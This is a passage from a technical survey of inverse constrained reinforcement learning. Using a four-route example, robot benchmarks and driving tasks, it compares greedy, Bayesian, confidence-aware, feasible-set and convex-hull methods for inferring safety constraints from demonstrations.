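$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\mathcal{D}} \,\|\, P_C) = \sum_\tau P_{\mathcal{D}}(\tau) \ln \frac{P_{\mathcal{D}}(\tau)}{P_C(\tau)} .$$

Here $P_{\mathcal{D}}(\tau)$ is the share of demonstrations that follow trajectory $\tau$, and $P_C(\tau)$ is the model's probability for it. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. Scobee and Sastry preferred it to the likelihood of the data set, which shrinks with every extra demonstration even if each demonstration is equally probable. They used a threshold of 0.1.

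All ten demonstrations on the four routes follow B, so the divergence is simply $-\ln P_C(B)$. It starts at 1.323 and falls as follows.

| Step | Route added | Probability that the current model gives it | Reduction in KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.724 | 1.287 |
| 2 | C or D (tied) | 0.0177 | 0.0178 |
| 3 | The other of the two | 0.0180 | 0.0181 |

With a threshold of 0.1, the learner adds A and stops. It leaves D permitted, although the true constraint forbids it. No other threshold recovers the true constraint either. Thresholds from 0.0178 up to 1.287 give {A}, and lower ones give {A, C, D}, because step 3 improves the fit slightly more than step 2 does.

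### What the threshold permits

Adding a piece reduces the divergence by $-\ln(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that a trajectory would violate the piece under the current model. A reduction of 0.1 corresponds to a $p$ of 9.5 percent. The learner therefore permits any state that fewer than 9.5 percent of trajectories would enter under the current model, regardless of what happens there.

This rule does not depend on the number of demonstrations, so it causes errors in both directions. With few demonstrations, the learner forbids safe states that are missing by chance. For example, a safe state that 20 percent of trajectories enter will be missing from a third of samples of five trajectories, and its reduction of 0.22 is well above the threshold.

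The learner can fail to infer a constraint even when many demonstrations give strong evidence for it. Suppose the expert behaves exactly as the maximum entropy model describes and makes 1,000 trips, taking C about 18 times and never taking D. If D were permitted, the probability that the expert would never take it would be about 2 in 100 million. But forbidding D still reduces the divergence by only 0.018, which is below the threshold of 0.1, so the learner permits it. The true constraint is identifiable for this kind of expert, but the learner will never find it with the threshold fixed at 0.1. Lowering the threshold as demonstrations accumulate would make use of the evidence.

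*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* still uses greedy selection with a threshold, for a mixed group of experts, but compares the threshold with the increase in log-likelihood summed over all demonstrations. That sum grows with the number of demonstrations. For ten trips along B, the increase at step 2 would be 0.18 instead of 0.018, so a threshold of 0.1 would let the learner forbid both C and D.

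The experiment in that 2026 paper used a 6 × 6 grid, with ten trajectories from an expert who liked grass and ten from one who liked rocks. The learner correctly forbade the water tiles. It also forbade several safe tiles that neither expert had visited, so greedy selection can forbid too much as well.

### A grid and sixteen volunteers

Scobee and Sastry first tested their method on a 9 × 9 grid. The agent had to get from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right, moving to any of the eight neighbouring cells, with a reward that favoured short paths. The true constraint combined forbidden states, actions and features. From 100 simulated demonstrations, the learner identified constraints of all three types, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. An agent heading right has almost no reason to make that move, so, as with route D, its absence from the demonstrations was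 unsurprising.

They also varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations, averaging over ten random samples for each setting. Their false-positive rate, the share of selected pieces that are not part of the true constraint, rose as the threshold fell. Adding demonstrations reduced it, since each new one can show that a suspected state is safe. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the model fitted the data closely, but many of the selected pieces were false. A threshold of 0.1 gave few false positives once there were enough demonstrations.

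The false-positive rate measures only over-restriction. A learner that selects one correct piece and stops has a rate of zero, however many true constraints it has missed.

In the second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The researchers divided the floor into cells one foot square. They estimated the reward from recordings of people crossing the same floor without the obstacle, so they could attribute any change in the paths to the obstacle. The learner detected an obstacle in the middle but missed some of its cells and wrongly marked three cells elsewhere. Finding the missed cells would have required a lower threshold, which might have added more false ones.

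Scobee and Sastry point out that the cells they did find make the rest of the obstacle unlikely to be visited. That holds for people walking between the same two points, but not for a robot sent to fetch something from one of the unmarked cells.

### A neural network with a sparsity penalty

The 2019 algorithm needs a finite list of states and a known, deterministic model of how actions lead from one to another. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) replaced the list with a neural network $\zeta(s,a)$, whose output lies between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 for permitted state-action pairs. For a trajectory $\tau$, $\zeta(\tau)$ is the product of the outputs at each step.

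Training alternates between the policy and the network. Reinforcement learning first finds a policy that earns a high reward while mostly avoiding pairs with low outputs. The network's parameters then move in the direction

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla \ln \zeta(\tau_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \nabla \ln \zeta(\hat\tau_j),$$

where the $\tau_i$ are demonstrations and the $\hat\tau_j$ are trajectories of the learner's current policy. This raises the output where the expert goes and lowers it where the learner goes. When both go to the same places equally often, the two terms cancel.

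To keep the constraint small, Anwar and colleagues subtracted a sparsity penalty, $\delta \sum |1 - \zeta(\tau)|$, with $\delta$ set to 0.5 or 0.6. The penalty pushes outputs towards 1, so the network is trained to forbid something only if doing so raises the likelihood enough to offset the penalty. The sum covers only the demonstrations and the learner's own trajectories, and neither the likelihood nor the penalty acts directly on a state that appears in none of them. The network's output there depends on how it extrapolates from the states it was trained on. In the example with four routes, a learner that optimises closely never tries D, so if each route had a separate output, D's would keep its starting value.

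The experiments included two simulated robots, a two-legged "half-cheetah" and a four-legged "ant", which earned reward for covering distance. Both could move backwards more easily, but the true constraint forbade going more than three units backwards. The new method reached the expert's level of reward, as did a baseline adapted from generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains a policy against a classifier trained to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the expert's. A simpler baseline, an ordinary classifier trained to separate the expert's trajectories from an unconstrained agent's, did much worse.

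The two leading methods produced different results when Anwar and colleagues transferred the ant's constraint to two other agents, an ant with two disabled legs and a point-shaped robot rewarded for circling the origin. Both agents reached expert-level reward with the new method's constraint. With either baseline's constraint, they committed no violations but earned less than an agent trained with no constraint, even though the test ended an episode as soon as an agent broke the true constraint. Anwar and colleagues concluded that both baselines had forbidden too much. This problem had not been visible in the adversarial baseline's performance on the original task.

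The transfer test supports the sparsity penalty as a remedy for over-restriction, but it is weak evidence about under-restriction, because the forbidden region was where the original agent had the strongest incentive to go. The robot benchmark that later papers use has the same limitation. Baert and colleagues describe running and swimming robots that can move more easily in the forbidden direction, and a pendulum-balancing robot that gets more reward in the forbidden area. These constraints all resemble A, which a known reward reveals, and not D.

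### Random transitions

The maximum entropy model needs a correction when actions have random outcomes. Entropy measures how unpredictable a distribution is, and the model picks the highest-entropy distribution over the expert's trajectories that fits the data. A trajectory's entropy comes partly from the agent's choices and partly from the environment's randomness. Baert and colleagues explain that maximising the sum of the two biases the model towards actions with uncertain and possibly dangerous outcomes. Causal entropy includes only the part from the agent's choices, given what the agent knows when it makes them. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recommends it for all environments with random transitions.

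McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, reformulated the greedy method using causal entropy. An agent in a random environment may be unable to rule out entering a forbidden state, so they used chance constraints, which permit an action only if its probability of leading to state $x$ is at most $\psi(x)$. Setting $\psi(x)$ to 0 forbids any risk of entering $x$, and setting it to 1 removes the constraint.

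This method also tends to forbid too much, because it underestimates how much risk the expert would accept. McPherson and colleagues proved that lowering $\psi$ never makes the demonstrations less probable, as long as it doesn't rule any of them out. Their algorithm therefore chooses the lowest value that the demonstrations allow, subject to a minimum that leaves the agent at least one action in every state. An expert who would accept a 20 percent risk, but never had a reason to take more than 5 percent, looks the same as one who would refuse anything above 5 percent.

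They tested the method on a grid where each move had a 10 percent chance of going in the wrong direction, with $\psi$ fixed at 0.25. From 100 simulated demonstrations, the first three selections greatly increased the likelihood, and the improvement dropped off after the fourth. The fifth selection was still correct, but the sixth was a safe cell on the edge of the area the expert had covered, while true constraints farther out remained undetected. Under the model, the unvisited cells an agent is most likely to enter are those beside the expert's usual paths, so the greedy rule tends to select them before more distant ones.

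Baert and colleagues (first released in 2023, published in a journal in 2025) extended causal entropy to continuous states and unknown transitions. Their learner seeks a policy that maximises reward plus $\beta$ times causal entropy while matching the expert's average features. The cost of a state-action pair is a weighted sum of its features. A feature's weight rises when the learner's policy produces that feature more often than the expert does, and falls when the policy produces it less often, but never below zero. If each state has its own feature, a state that neither the learner nor the expert visits keeps its initial weight. In practice they used a neural network, so the cost of an unvisited state depends on how the network extrapolates, as in the method of Anwar and colleagues.

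In their grid experiment, the agent moved to a random neighbouring cell with a set probability, regardless of the action it chose. As they raised that probability from 0 to 0.5, their method earned slightly less reward and produced slightly more violations. Methods based on ordinary entropy failed at the higher probabilities. The sampling method of Chou and colleagues recovered the constraint perfectly when there was no randomness, but did not do so consistently once randomness was added.

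Here $\beta$ controls how small the constraint is. A higher $\beta$ makes the learner less likely to favour one of several equally good paths, so the learned cost rules out only what is needed to match the expert. The best value is hard to predict. A simulated swimming robot violated the constraint in 33 percent of time steps at $\beta = 0.00001$, 0.2 percent at 0.0001 and 12 percent at 0.001. Baert and colleagues recommend tuning $\beta$ for each environment, but measuring violations requires the true constraint, which a learner outside a benchmark doesn't have. They also warn that their method does not guarantee safety when an agent strays far from the optimal path.

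### Few pieces can still forbid a lot

Greedy selection limits the number of pieces, but each step adds the piece that rules out the most probability, which favours broad pieces over narrow ones. Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2021) encountered this problem in *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference*, which adapts the method to a swinging pendulum. A larger forbidden region can account for more of a demonstrator's apparent mistakes, so they advised using candidates of equal size. They divided the pendulum's angles and speeds into 100 equal cells and made one forbidden. With suitable settings, the forbidden cell was among the five most likely after nine demonstrations.

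Features are rarely equal in size. Suppose routes A and D are unpaved and the learner may forbid unpaved roads as a single piece. That piece reduces the divergence by 1.305, compared with 1.287 for A alone, so the learner selects it and recovers the true constraint. If A and C are the unpaved routes instead, the learner selects the same piece for the same reason and infers {A, C}, which forbids a safe route and permits D. The ten demonstrations are identical in both cases, so the different results come from the list of features, which someone wrote beforehand.

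Preferring a constraint with few pieces also assumes something about states the expert did not visit. This is reasonable if dangers are rare or if needless restrictions badly hinder the agent, as the baselines' constraints hindered the robots. But it tends to permit unvisited states that should be forbidden, which becomes dangerous when the reward changes.

Stocking and colleagues also showed how to calculate confidence in a single suspected constraint by comparing two explanations for why the demonstrations never violate it, a real prohibition and chance. Suppose the learner already knows that A is forbidden and gives D an even chance of being forbidden too. If D were permitted, ten trips would all miss it 84 percent of the time, so seeing ten trips without D raises the probability that it is forbidden only from 50 to 54 percent. The greedy learner permits D anyway, without considering how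 much harm D might do.

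## Keeping a probability for each constraint: Bayesian and confidence-based methods

A learner does not have to settle on one constraint. It can give every candidate a probability, update the probabilities as demonstrations arrive, and plan with whatever doubt remains. Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022), in *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a method of this kind for ICRL. It rests on Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a constraint $C$ after the demonstrations $\mathcal{D}$:

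$$P(C \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{P(\mathcal{D} \mid C)\, P(C)}{\sum_{C'} P(\mathcal{D} \mid C')\, P(C')} .$$

Here $P(C)$ is the prior, the probability before any data, and $P(C \mid \mathcal{D})$ is the posterior. The likelihood $P(\mathcal{D} \mid C)$ comes from a model of the expert, such as the maximum entropy model.

### What ten demonstrations do to the prior

Suppose the learner on the four routes starts by giving A, C and D each an independent 50 percent chance of being forbidden. Each of the eight candidates then starts with a probability of one eighth. After ten trips along B, {A, C, D} has a probability of 0.297, {A, C} and {A, D} have 0.248 each, and {A} has 0.207. The four candidates that permit A have a combined probability of about two in a million.

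The most restrictive constraint still ranks first, as it did under maximum likelihood, but the learner now also assigns it a probability, which is below 0.5. The probabilities of the two candidates that forbid D add up to 0.545, about the same small rise from 0.5 as in the calculation based on Stocking and colleagues' method. A different prior would have given a different answer.

| Prior probability that each route is forbidden | Posterior for A | Posterior for C, and for D |
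|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99998 | 0.117 |
| 0.5 | 0.999998 | 0.545 |
| 0.9 | 0.9999998 | 0.915 |

Learners with very different priors end up agreeing about A but still disagree about D almost as much as they did at the start. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) makes this dependence on the prior explicit in a related problem, where an agent has to explore states that the expert's demonstrations do not cover. It expresses the remaining uncertainty as a prior over the cost of exploring those states, and someone has to specify that prior.

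Eight candidates are easy to list, but the number doubles with each added state, so on larger problems the learner draws samples from the posterior instead. The standard Metropolis algorithm starts with any constraint that permits the demonstrations and repeatedly proposes a small change, such as forbidding a permitted state or permitting a forbidden one. If the change increases the product of prior and likelihood, the algorithm accepts it. Otherwise, it accepts the change with probability equal to the ratio of the new product to the old one. The share of time the sampler spends on each constraint approaches that constraint's posterior probability.

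With even priors on the four routes, the sampler accepts every proposal to forbid D and about 84 percent of proposals to permit it again, so it keeps switching D between forbidden and permitted. It accepts only about one in several hundred thousand proposals to permit A.

Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown argue that their method improves on earlier ones because it can learn from fragments of trajectories and from suboptimal experts, and because it works in environments with random transitions. They found that it inferred constraints more accurately than existing methods and led to safer policies. They also proposed using the posterior to decide which data to collect next and to train policies that allow for several possible constraints.

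Sampling can be slow, because judging a proposed constraint may require working out how the expert would behave under it. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) describes a method that avoids computing a new policy at each iteration. The learner uses a person's ranking of groups of demonstrations, which can differ in how badly they violate the constraint. If one group contained trips along D and the person ranked it below the others, the learner would have a reason to suspect D, which it could not get from any number of safe trips along B.

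### Approximating the posterior with a neural network

In continuous spaces the learner cannot store a separate probability for each state. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to output a distribution instead. For each state-action pair, the network gives the parameters $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ of a Beta distribution over $\phi(s,a)$, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far the action should be allowed in that state. The wider the distribution, the less sure the learner is about that pair.

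Training searches for the distribution $q$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[\ln P(\mathcal{D} \mid \phi)\big] \;-\; \sum_{(s,a)\,\in\,\mathcal{D}} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\phi \mid s,a) \,\|\, p(\phi)\big),$$

where $p(\phi)$ is the prior, also a Beta distribution. The first term rewards explaining the demonstrations. The second keeps $q$ close to the prior, and it takes over the job of the sparsity penalty that Anwar and colleagues had used, while also controlling how wide the distributions are.

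The second term sums only over pairs in the data set, a shortcut that makes training on small batches easier. The first term also covers pairs that the learner's own policy visits, because estimating it involves trajectories from that policy. But if neither the data nor the policy reaches a pair, nothing in the objective pulls the network towards the prior there. An exact posterior would stay near the prior at such a pair, whereas the network extrapolates, as Anwar and colleagues' network does. A narrow distribution at an unvisited state may therefore not reflect any evidence.

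The benchmark tests these methods on grids, five simulated robots and driving tasks built from recordings of a German highway. Because nobody knows the exact constraints that human drivers obey, Liu, Luo and colleagues added constraints and trained artificial experts to respect them. They then judged each learned constraint by how often the resulting policy broke the true constraint and how much reward it collected before doing so. They reason that a place no expert visited must be unsafe, which is sound for most of their robots but would not be for route C.

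### Letting the user set the confidence

Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, point out that earlier Bayesian methods computed a distribution over constraints but returned only its mean. The mean can hide how little the learner knows. On the four routes, a learner that forbids whatever is more likely forbidden than not would forbid C and D with a prior of 0.5. With a prior of 0.45, its posterior would be 0.495 and it would permit both.

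Their method asks the user for a confidence level $\lambda$, such as 90 percent, and aims to return a constraint that is at least as restrictive as the true one with that probability. They let $\phi(\tau)$ be the share of people who would judge a trajectory $\tau$ safe, and describe the learner's uncertainty about it with a Beta distribution. The learner then uses a cautious estimate $\phi^*(\tau)$, the largest value for which

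$$P\big(\phi(\tau) \ge \phi^*(\tau)\big) \ge \lambda .$$

The two parameters of the distribution work like counts. A network compares $\tau$ with each demonstration and adds a fraction to either the "safe" or the "unsafe" count. With no evidence either way, the distribution is uniform, so its mean is 0.5 and its cautious estimate at 90 percent confidence is only 0.1. With nine counts for "safe" and none for "unsafe", the mean is 0.91 and the cautious estimate is 0.79. Unfamiliar trajectories therefore get low scores when the user demands high confidence, provided that the network assigns them low counts. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the demonstrations probable, which does not directly push it to assign low counts to trajectories unlike those in its training data.

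Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues tested the method on the five robots, with noise added to their movements, and on two highway tasks, repeating each experiment 50 times. At 70 percent confidence, the violation rate fell below 30 percent for every robot except the pendulum, on which all the methods did poorly. They also tested confidence levels of 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent on a two-legged walking robot with 150 demonstrations, and found that higher confidence led to fewer violations but also less reward.

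Experiments on the same robot also tested whether the method can be used to detect when there are too few demonstrations. The user specifies a confidence level and a desired reward, and if the policy falls short of that reward, the user collects more demonstrations. At 80 percent confidence, the violation rate ended below 20 percent with 100, 200 and 300 demonstrations, and the reward rose with each increase in demonstrations. The variational method of Liu and colleagues had more violations and less reward in all three cases.

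Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues take a violation rate below 20 percent as consistent with a confidence of 80 percent, but these are different quantities. The confidence is the probability that the inferred constraint is restrictive enough. The violation rate is the share of one policy's trajectories, under one reward, that break the true constraint. If the inferred constraint is too loose, the violation rate may still be zero until the reward changes. This happens on the four routes when the learner wrongly permits D.

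One could test the learner's confidence away from the expert's path by taking many environments with known constraints, collecting the unvisited states that the learner labeled safe with 90 percent confidence, and counting how many were safe. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* comes closer to this test by counting false positives and false negatives in the recovered obstacle against the true one. These counts measure the recovered obstacle's accuracy, but a learner that makes few errors can still assign the wrong confidence where it makes them.

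### Planning with the doubt that remains

In 2020, Chou and colleagues built a planner that takes a belief over constraints into account. They did so because it is safer to restrict a robot to states permitted by every constraint consistent with the demonstrations, but this often fails. Those states may form a tiny or disconnected region with no path to the goal.

They assumed that the unsafe set is a union of boxes, with parameters $\theta$ giving the positions of the sides. An optimiser finds the largest box-shaped region of parameter values for which all the demonstrations are locally optimal, removes it, and searches again until nothing is left. The removed regions together form the full set of consistent constraints. Their likelihood is simpler than the maximum entropy model. It is the same for every constraint under which the demonstrations are locally optimal, and zero for every other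 constraint. The posterior is therefore the prior with the inconsistent constraints removed and the rest rescaled to sum to one. On the four routes, this rule would leave the probability that D is forbidden at exactly its prior value.

They used a uniform prior over the parameters, which does not make every uncertain state equally likely to be unsafe. If the demonstrations show that an obstacle is between 1 and 3 metres tall, with every height in that range equally likely, a robot flying at 1.5 metres has a 75 percent chance of hitting it, and one flying at 2.8 metres has a 10 percent chance. The learner can draw conclusions about these heights only because it assumes the obstacle is a box.

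The planner can use this belief to minimise cost while keeping the probability of safety above a chosen level, to find the safest path available, or to minimise the ratio of cost to the probability of safety. Whenever the robot's sensors reveal something about the constraint, the planner updates the belief and replans.

In one experiment, a simulated quadrotor carried a load of unknown weight past an obstacle of uncertain width, after a single demonstration. The planner's paths violated 0.54 constraints on average, compared with 1.30 for a method that enforced a random sample of the possible constraints. An optimistic planner, which avoided only what every candidate constraint forbids and replanned after each violation, averaged 9.10. In a maze with five partly known obstacles, the new planner reached the goal with a squared control effort of 1.28, compared with 6.29 for a planner that stayed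 where safety was certain and 5.51 for one that explored optimistically.

Chou and colleagues proved that, under the belief, a path from their main planner is at least as safe as required. In the quadrotor and maze tests, they drew the true constraints from that same belief, so the prior was correct by design. In a third experiment, the prior was wrong. A robot arm had learned about a shelf from two demonstrations and assumed that the unsafe set was one box, which gave the true constraint a probability of zero. The error came to light only when the arm, on its way around the shelf, hit a second box that the demonstrations had not revealed. No single box could fit both the collision and the earlier data, so the learner switched to two boxes, recomputed its belief and reached the goal. The arm travelled 8.19 radians, compared with 18.24 for a planner without the demonstrations and 143.31 for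 an optimistic one.

None of the three planning rules includes the harm that a violation would do. In the earlier task, C and D are worth 12 points and B is worth 9. If D is forbidden with probability $p$ and a violation subtracts $H$ points, D has a higher expected value than B whenever $pH < 3$. The agent should therefore choose D over B if the harm is below 6 points at $p = 0.5$, or below 30 points at $p = 0.1$. Since the demonstrations barely change $p$, the choice of prior largely determines whether the agent takes the risk.

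### Doubt that more demonstrations can remove

A posterior of 0.545 does not show whether further demonstrations would help. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues use the term epistemic uncertainty for uncertainty that comes from limited data, which collecting more data can resolve. A tie between constraints can produce the same posterior, but more demonstrations would not break it.

The learner can tell two candidate constraint sets apart by comparing how the expert would behave under each. Suppose C has appeared once in the demonstrations, so only {A} and {A, D} remain, with even odds. If D is forbidden, each further demonstration adds an average of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\{A,D\}} \,\|\, P_{\{A\}})$ to the log-odds in favour of {A, D}. Reaching 95 percent confidence requires log-odds of $\ln 19$, or about 2.94.

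| Expert | Evidence about D per demonstration | Demonstrations needed for 95 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy, $\beta = 1$ | 0.0178 | About 165 |
| Maximum entropy, $\beta = 2$ | 0.000335 | About 8,800 |
| Perfect optimiser | 0 | No number is enough |

Liu and colleagues' survey describes the assumption behind the first two rows as bounded rationality, meaning that the expert takes every permitted action with some positive probability, however poor the action is. If the expert is instead a perfect optimiser, it never takes C or D. A learner that uses the assumption will then grow steadily more certain, as data accumulates, that D is forbidden, and equally certain that C is, even though C is permitted.

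The test for whether there are enough demonstrations has a similar limitation. Ten demonstrations pass the test for a user who wants 9 points in the original task but fail it for a user who wants 12 points in the new task. If the expert is a perfect optimiser, recording more demonstrations of the original task will never change the second result.

### Feasible cost sets

A learner can also keep a set of possible costs without attaching probabilities to them. Yue and colleagues took this approach in 2024 and defined a feasible cost set, which contains the cost functions that make the expert's policy optimal. They then asked how a learner should explore an unfamiliar environment to estimate the set. At each state it visits, their learner observes where its action leads and which action the expert would take there. After $N$ visits to a state-action pair, the error in its cost is, with high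 probability, at most

$$\min\left\{ \sigma \sqrt{\frac{\ell}{2N}},\; C_{\max} \right\},$$

where $C_{\max}$ is the largest possible cost, $\ell$ grows only logarithmically with $N$, and $\sigma$ depends on the task. Halving the error takes roughly four times as many visits. The bound is looser when the smallest non-zero reward advantage is tiny, since small errors in the model can then change which actions seem better than the expert's.

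Their first exploration strategy, BEAR, treats this error bound as a reward, so the learner seeks out the pairs whose estimates are most uncertain. The second, PCSE, considers only policies that could still be optimal and that keep the estimated cost within a limited margin. It therefore avoids exploring places that no good policy would visit. In four grid environments where 5 percent of moves were random, PCSE needed the fewest samples of the six strategies compared, which included random exploration.

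Despite its name, the "feasible cost set" contains only the smallest explanations, unlike the list Chou and colleagues compiled on their small grid, which includes every constraint that fits. This is why D is non-critical in Yue and colleagues' classification. On the four routes with a hard constraint, the set's members differ only in how heavily they penalise A, and the true constraint is not among them. The guarantee that the estimated set approaches the feasible set therefore gives no information about D.

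The experiments showed the same gap. In two of the four grids, the similarity between the learned and true constraints levelled off below its maximum, although the learned policies approached the expert's reward and cost. Yue and colleagues explain that the missing constraints do not influence the expert's best behaviour. Exploration can reduce the learner's uncertainty about how the environment works and what the expert prefers, but in these grids a learner that knew both perfectly could still omit the same forbidden cells.

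## Treating everything not demonstrated as unsafe: convex constraint learning

Most of the methods so far compare the expert's choice with a more rewarding one, so they require the expert's reward. Recordings of ordinary traffic don't include it, and drivers differ in where they are going and how fast they like to get there. In 2023, Lindner and colleagues proposed Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL) for such data. It uses demonstrations from several experts who pursue different, unknown goals under the same constraints, and it treats everything the demonstrations don't prove safe as unsafe. Maximum likelihood without a penalty also tends to forbid whatever the expert did not do, but as a side effect, whereas CoCoRL is deliberately restrictive to obtain a safety guarantee.

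### Why mixtures of safe behaviour are safe

CoCoRL describes each state-action pair by a list of numerical features $f(s,a)$, such as whether a car is speeding. It assumes that every cost is a weighted sum of these features, $c(s,a) = w \cdot f(s,a)$, with unknown weights $w$. Let $f(\pi)$ be the expected discounted total of each feature under policy $\pi$. The policy's expected cost is then $J_c(\pi) = w \cdot f(\pi)$.

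The convex hull of a set of points contains all their weighted averages, with weights $\lambda_i$ that are never negative and add up to one. Suppose that $f(\pi) = \sum_i \lambda_i f(\pi_i)$ for demonstrated policies $\pi_i$ that all keep within a budget $\epsilon$. Then

$$J_c(\pi) = w \cdot \sum_i \lambda_i f(\pi_i) = \sum_i \lambda_i J_c(\pi_i) \le \sum_i \lambda_i\, \epsilon = \epsilon .$$

Any policy whose features lie in the hull therefore satisfies every constraint, and the learner never has to estimate the weights. The experts have to be safe but don't have to be good at their tasks.

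For example, suppose the only dangers in driving are speeding and tailgating, and the two features count the seconds of each per trip. The true limits, which the learner doesn't know, are averages of 4 seconds of speeding and 3 seconds of tailgating. Three drivers average (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 3). A new policy that averages (2, 1) is safe because

$$(2, 1) = \tfrac{1}{2}(4, 0) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0, 3) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0, 0) .$$

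A policy that averages (3, 2) also stays within both limits, but CoCoRL treats it as unsafe because it lies outside the triangle formed by the three drivers. If a fourth driver averages (4, 3), the hull becomes the full rectangle of safe policies, which includes (3, 2).

CoCoRL converts each face of the hull into a cost with a budget. For the first three drivers, the sloping side of the triangle becomes $3x + 4y \le 12$, where $x$ is speeding and $y$ is tailgating. A standard constrained reinforcement learning algorithm then maximises the new task's reward within these budgets.

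The hull can exclude very careful behaviour. Without the driver at (0, 0), it would shrink to the line between (4, 0) and (0, 3), and a driver who never speeds or tailgates would be outside it. CoCoRL does not assume that more speeding or tailgating is worse. A user who knows this could also permit any policy with less of both features than some policy in the hull, and the same inequality would prove it safe.

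The argument applies to averages of features, not to positions. A cell that lies between visited cells can still be unsafe, as on the 5 × 5 grid of Chou and colleagues, where the expert walks all the way around the unsafe U. The guarantee also covers only average cost. Under a soft constraint, a policy that averages one second of tailgating per trip might tailgate for ten seconds on one trip in ten.

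The learner has to estimate each expert's averages from recordings. With a discount factor of 0.9, a discounted cost can range from 0 to 10. For four constraints and 200 experts, by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, 484 trajectories per expert are enough to ensure with 95 percent confidence that no policy in the estimated hull exceeds a budget by more than 1. Lindner and colleagues' formula gives only 194 with four features, but its derivation omits squares that the underlying inequality requires. They also describe a smaller hull that allows for estimation error, but it can be empty when each expert has few recordings. The learner then needs a further assumption, for example that every recorded trip was safe by itself.

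### How the permitted set grows

Lindner and colleagues measured how much reward the learner loses compared with the best safe policy. They proved that this loss eventually disappears if new tasks come from the same distribution as the experts' tasks and if rewards are also weighted sums of the features.

For perfectly optimal experts, the proof uses the corners of the true safe set. A reward of this form always has an optimal policy at a corner, so each expert reveals one corner. A new task causes a loss only if its best corner has not yet appeared. If the safe set has ten corners, the formula requires about 1,060 demonstrated policies to keep the probability of any loss below 5 percent. The number of corners can grow quickly with the number of features, and the number of demonstrations required grows with it.

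They proved a similar result for experts who choose better policies exponentially more often, as in the maximum entropy model. Such experts occasionally choose poor but safe policies, so the hull eventually fills the safe set. But the formula for the number of demonstrations needed is far too pessimistic to guide data collection. With ten corners, four features, a discount factor of 0.9 and $\beta = 1$, it gives about $10^{18}$.

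If the experts are optimal, the learner can also prove that some policies are unsafe. Suppose all four drivers are optimal and their rewards are not trivial. A policy that averages (5, 4) must then be unsafe, because the driver at (4, 3) would have preferred it. A policy that averages (5, 1) also breaks the speeding limit, but the learner can't tell from the demonstrations whether it is safe. Lindner and colleagues suggest such undecided policies as a starting point for requesting new demonstrations.

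### Why ordinary IRL can fail on the same data

One alternative is to apply IRL to all the experts together and treat what their inferred rewards share as a penalty for breaking the constraint. Lindner and colleagues gave an example where this fails. There are two actions, and each may be used at most half the time, so every safe expert must choose between them with equal probability. This policy is optimal only if the reward values both actions equally. Always taking the first action is then optimal too, although it breaks the constraint.

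Knowing the experts' rewards doesn't solve the problem. Suppose one expert earns 1 point for either action, and another earns 0 for the first and 1 for the second. The penalty must be the same for both actions to make the first expert indifferent, but 1 point higher for the second action to make the other expert indifferent, so no single penalty can do both. Kim and colleagues point out that their method avoids this result because it scales the penalty separately for each task. The example also depends on a soft constraint, since a large enough penalty can enforce an outright ban under both rewards.

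### Gridworlds and a road junction

Lindner and colleagues tested CoCoRL on 10 × 10 grids with 20 randomly placed goal cells and 10 cells that the agent could visit only a limited number of times on average. They used 100 random seeds and compared CoCoRL with three versions of IRL, one of which knew the experts' rewards. They also included an idealised imitator that stored the experts' exact policies and picked the best one for each new reward.

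CoCoRL returned safe policies in all three settings tested: the original tasks, new goals on the same grid, and a grid where moves no longer had random outcomes. None of the IRL methods learned safe policies. The imitator performed exactly as well as CoCoRL in the first two settings but became unsafe when the randomness was removed, because the same actions then led to different states. CoCoRL's limits apply to the features a policy produces, so they remain valid when the environment changes.

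The driving test used a simulated junction with other cars. The true constraints limited how often the car could speed, get too close to another car, collide or leave the road. They allowed speeding in up to 20 percent of time steps and collisions in up to 5 percent, so a policy could count as safe and still crash sometimes. The demonstrations came from artificial drivers with different destinations and preferences.

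CoCoRL's policies stayed within the limits, and with about 200 demonstrations they also earned high rewards. When the hull was small, the search sometimes failed to find a policy inside it, and the car stopped before the junction and earned no reward. The IRL policies earned reasonable rewards and usually avoided crashes, but they violated speed limits and safe distances when these conflicted with the reward. In one transfer test, the experts only turned left or right, but the learner had to go straight. CoCoRL did this safely, while the imitator could only turn.

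### Can the learner do anything new?

Kim and colleagues objected in 2023 that CoCoRL only replays what the experts did, so it cannot generalise meaningfully and might do very badly on a new task. The grid results support this objection. The features in the grid were the visits to each state-action pair, so every policy in the hull visited each pair as often as some mixture of the experts did. When the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the best point in the hull is always a corner, and every corner is a demonstrated policy, which is why an imitator that picked the best recorded expert did as well as CoCoRL.

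Of the four routes, CoCoRL has demonstrations of only B. In the new task, where C and D are each worth 12 points, it therefore behaves like an agent that obeys {A, C, D}, taking B and earning 3 points less than it safely could. With a single recorded trip along C, it would safely earn 12 points. Because the constraint is hard, it can treat each trip as a separate safe policy, so the hull would then include C but not D. CoCoRL doesn't need to know the expert's reward or how closely the expert optimises it.

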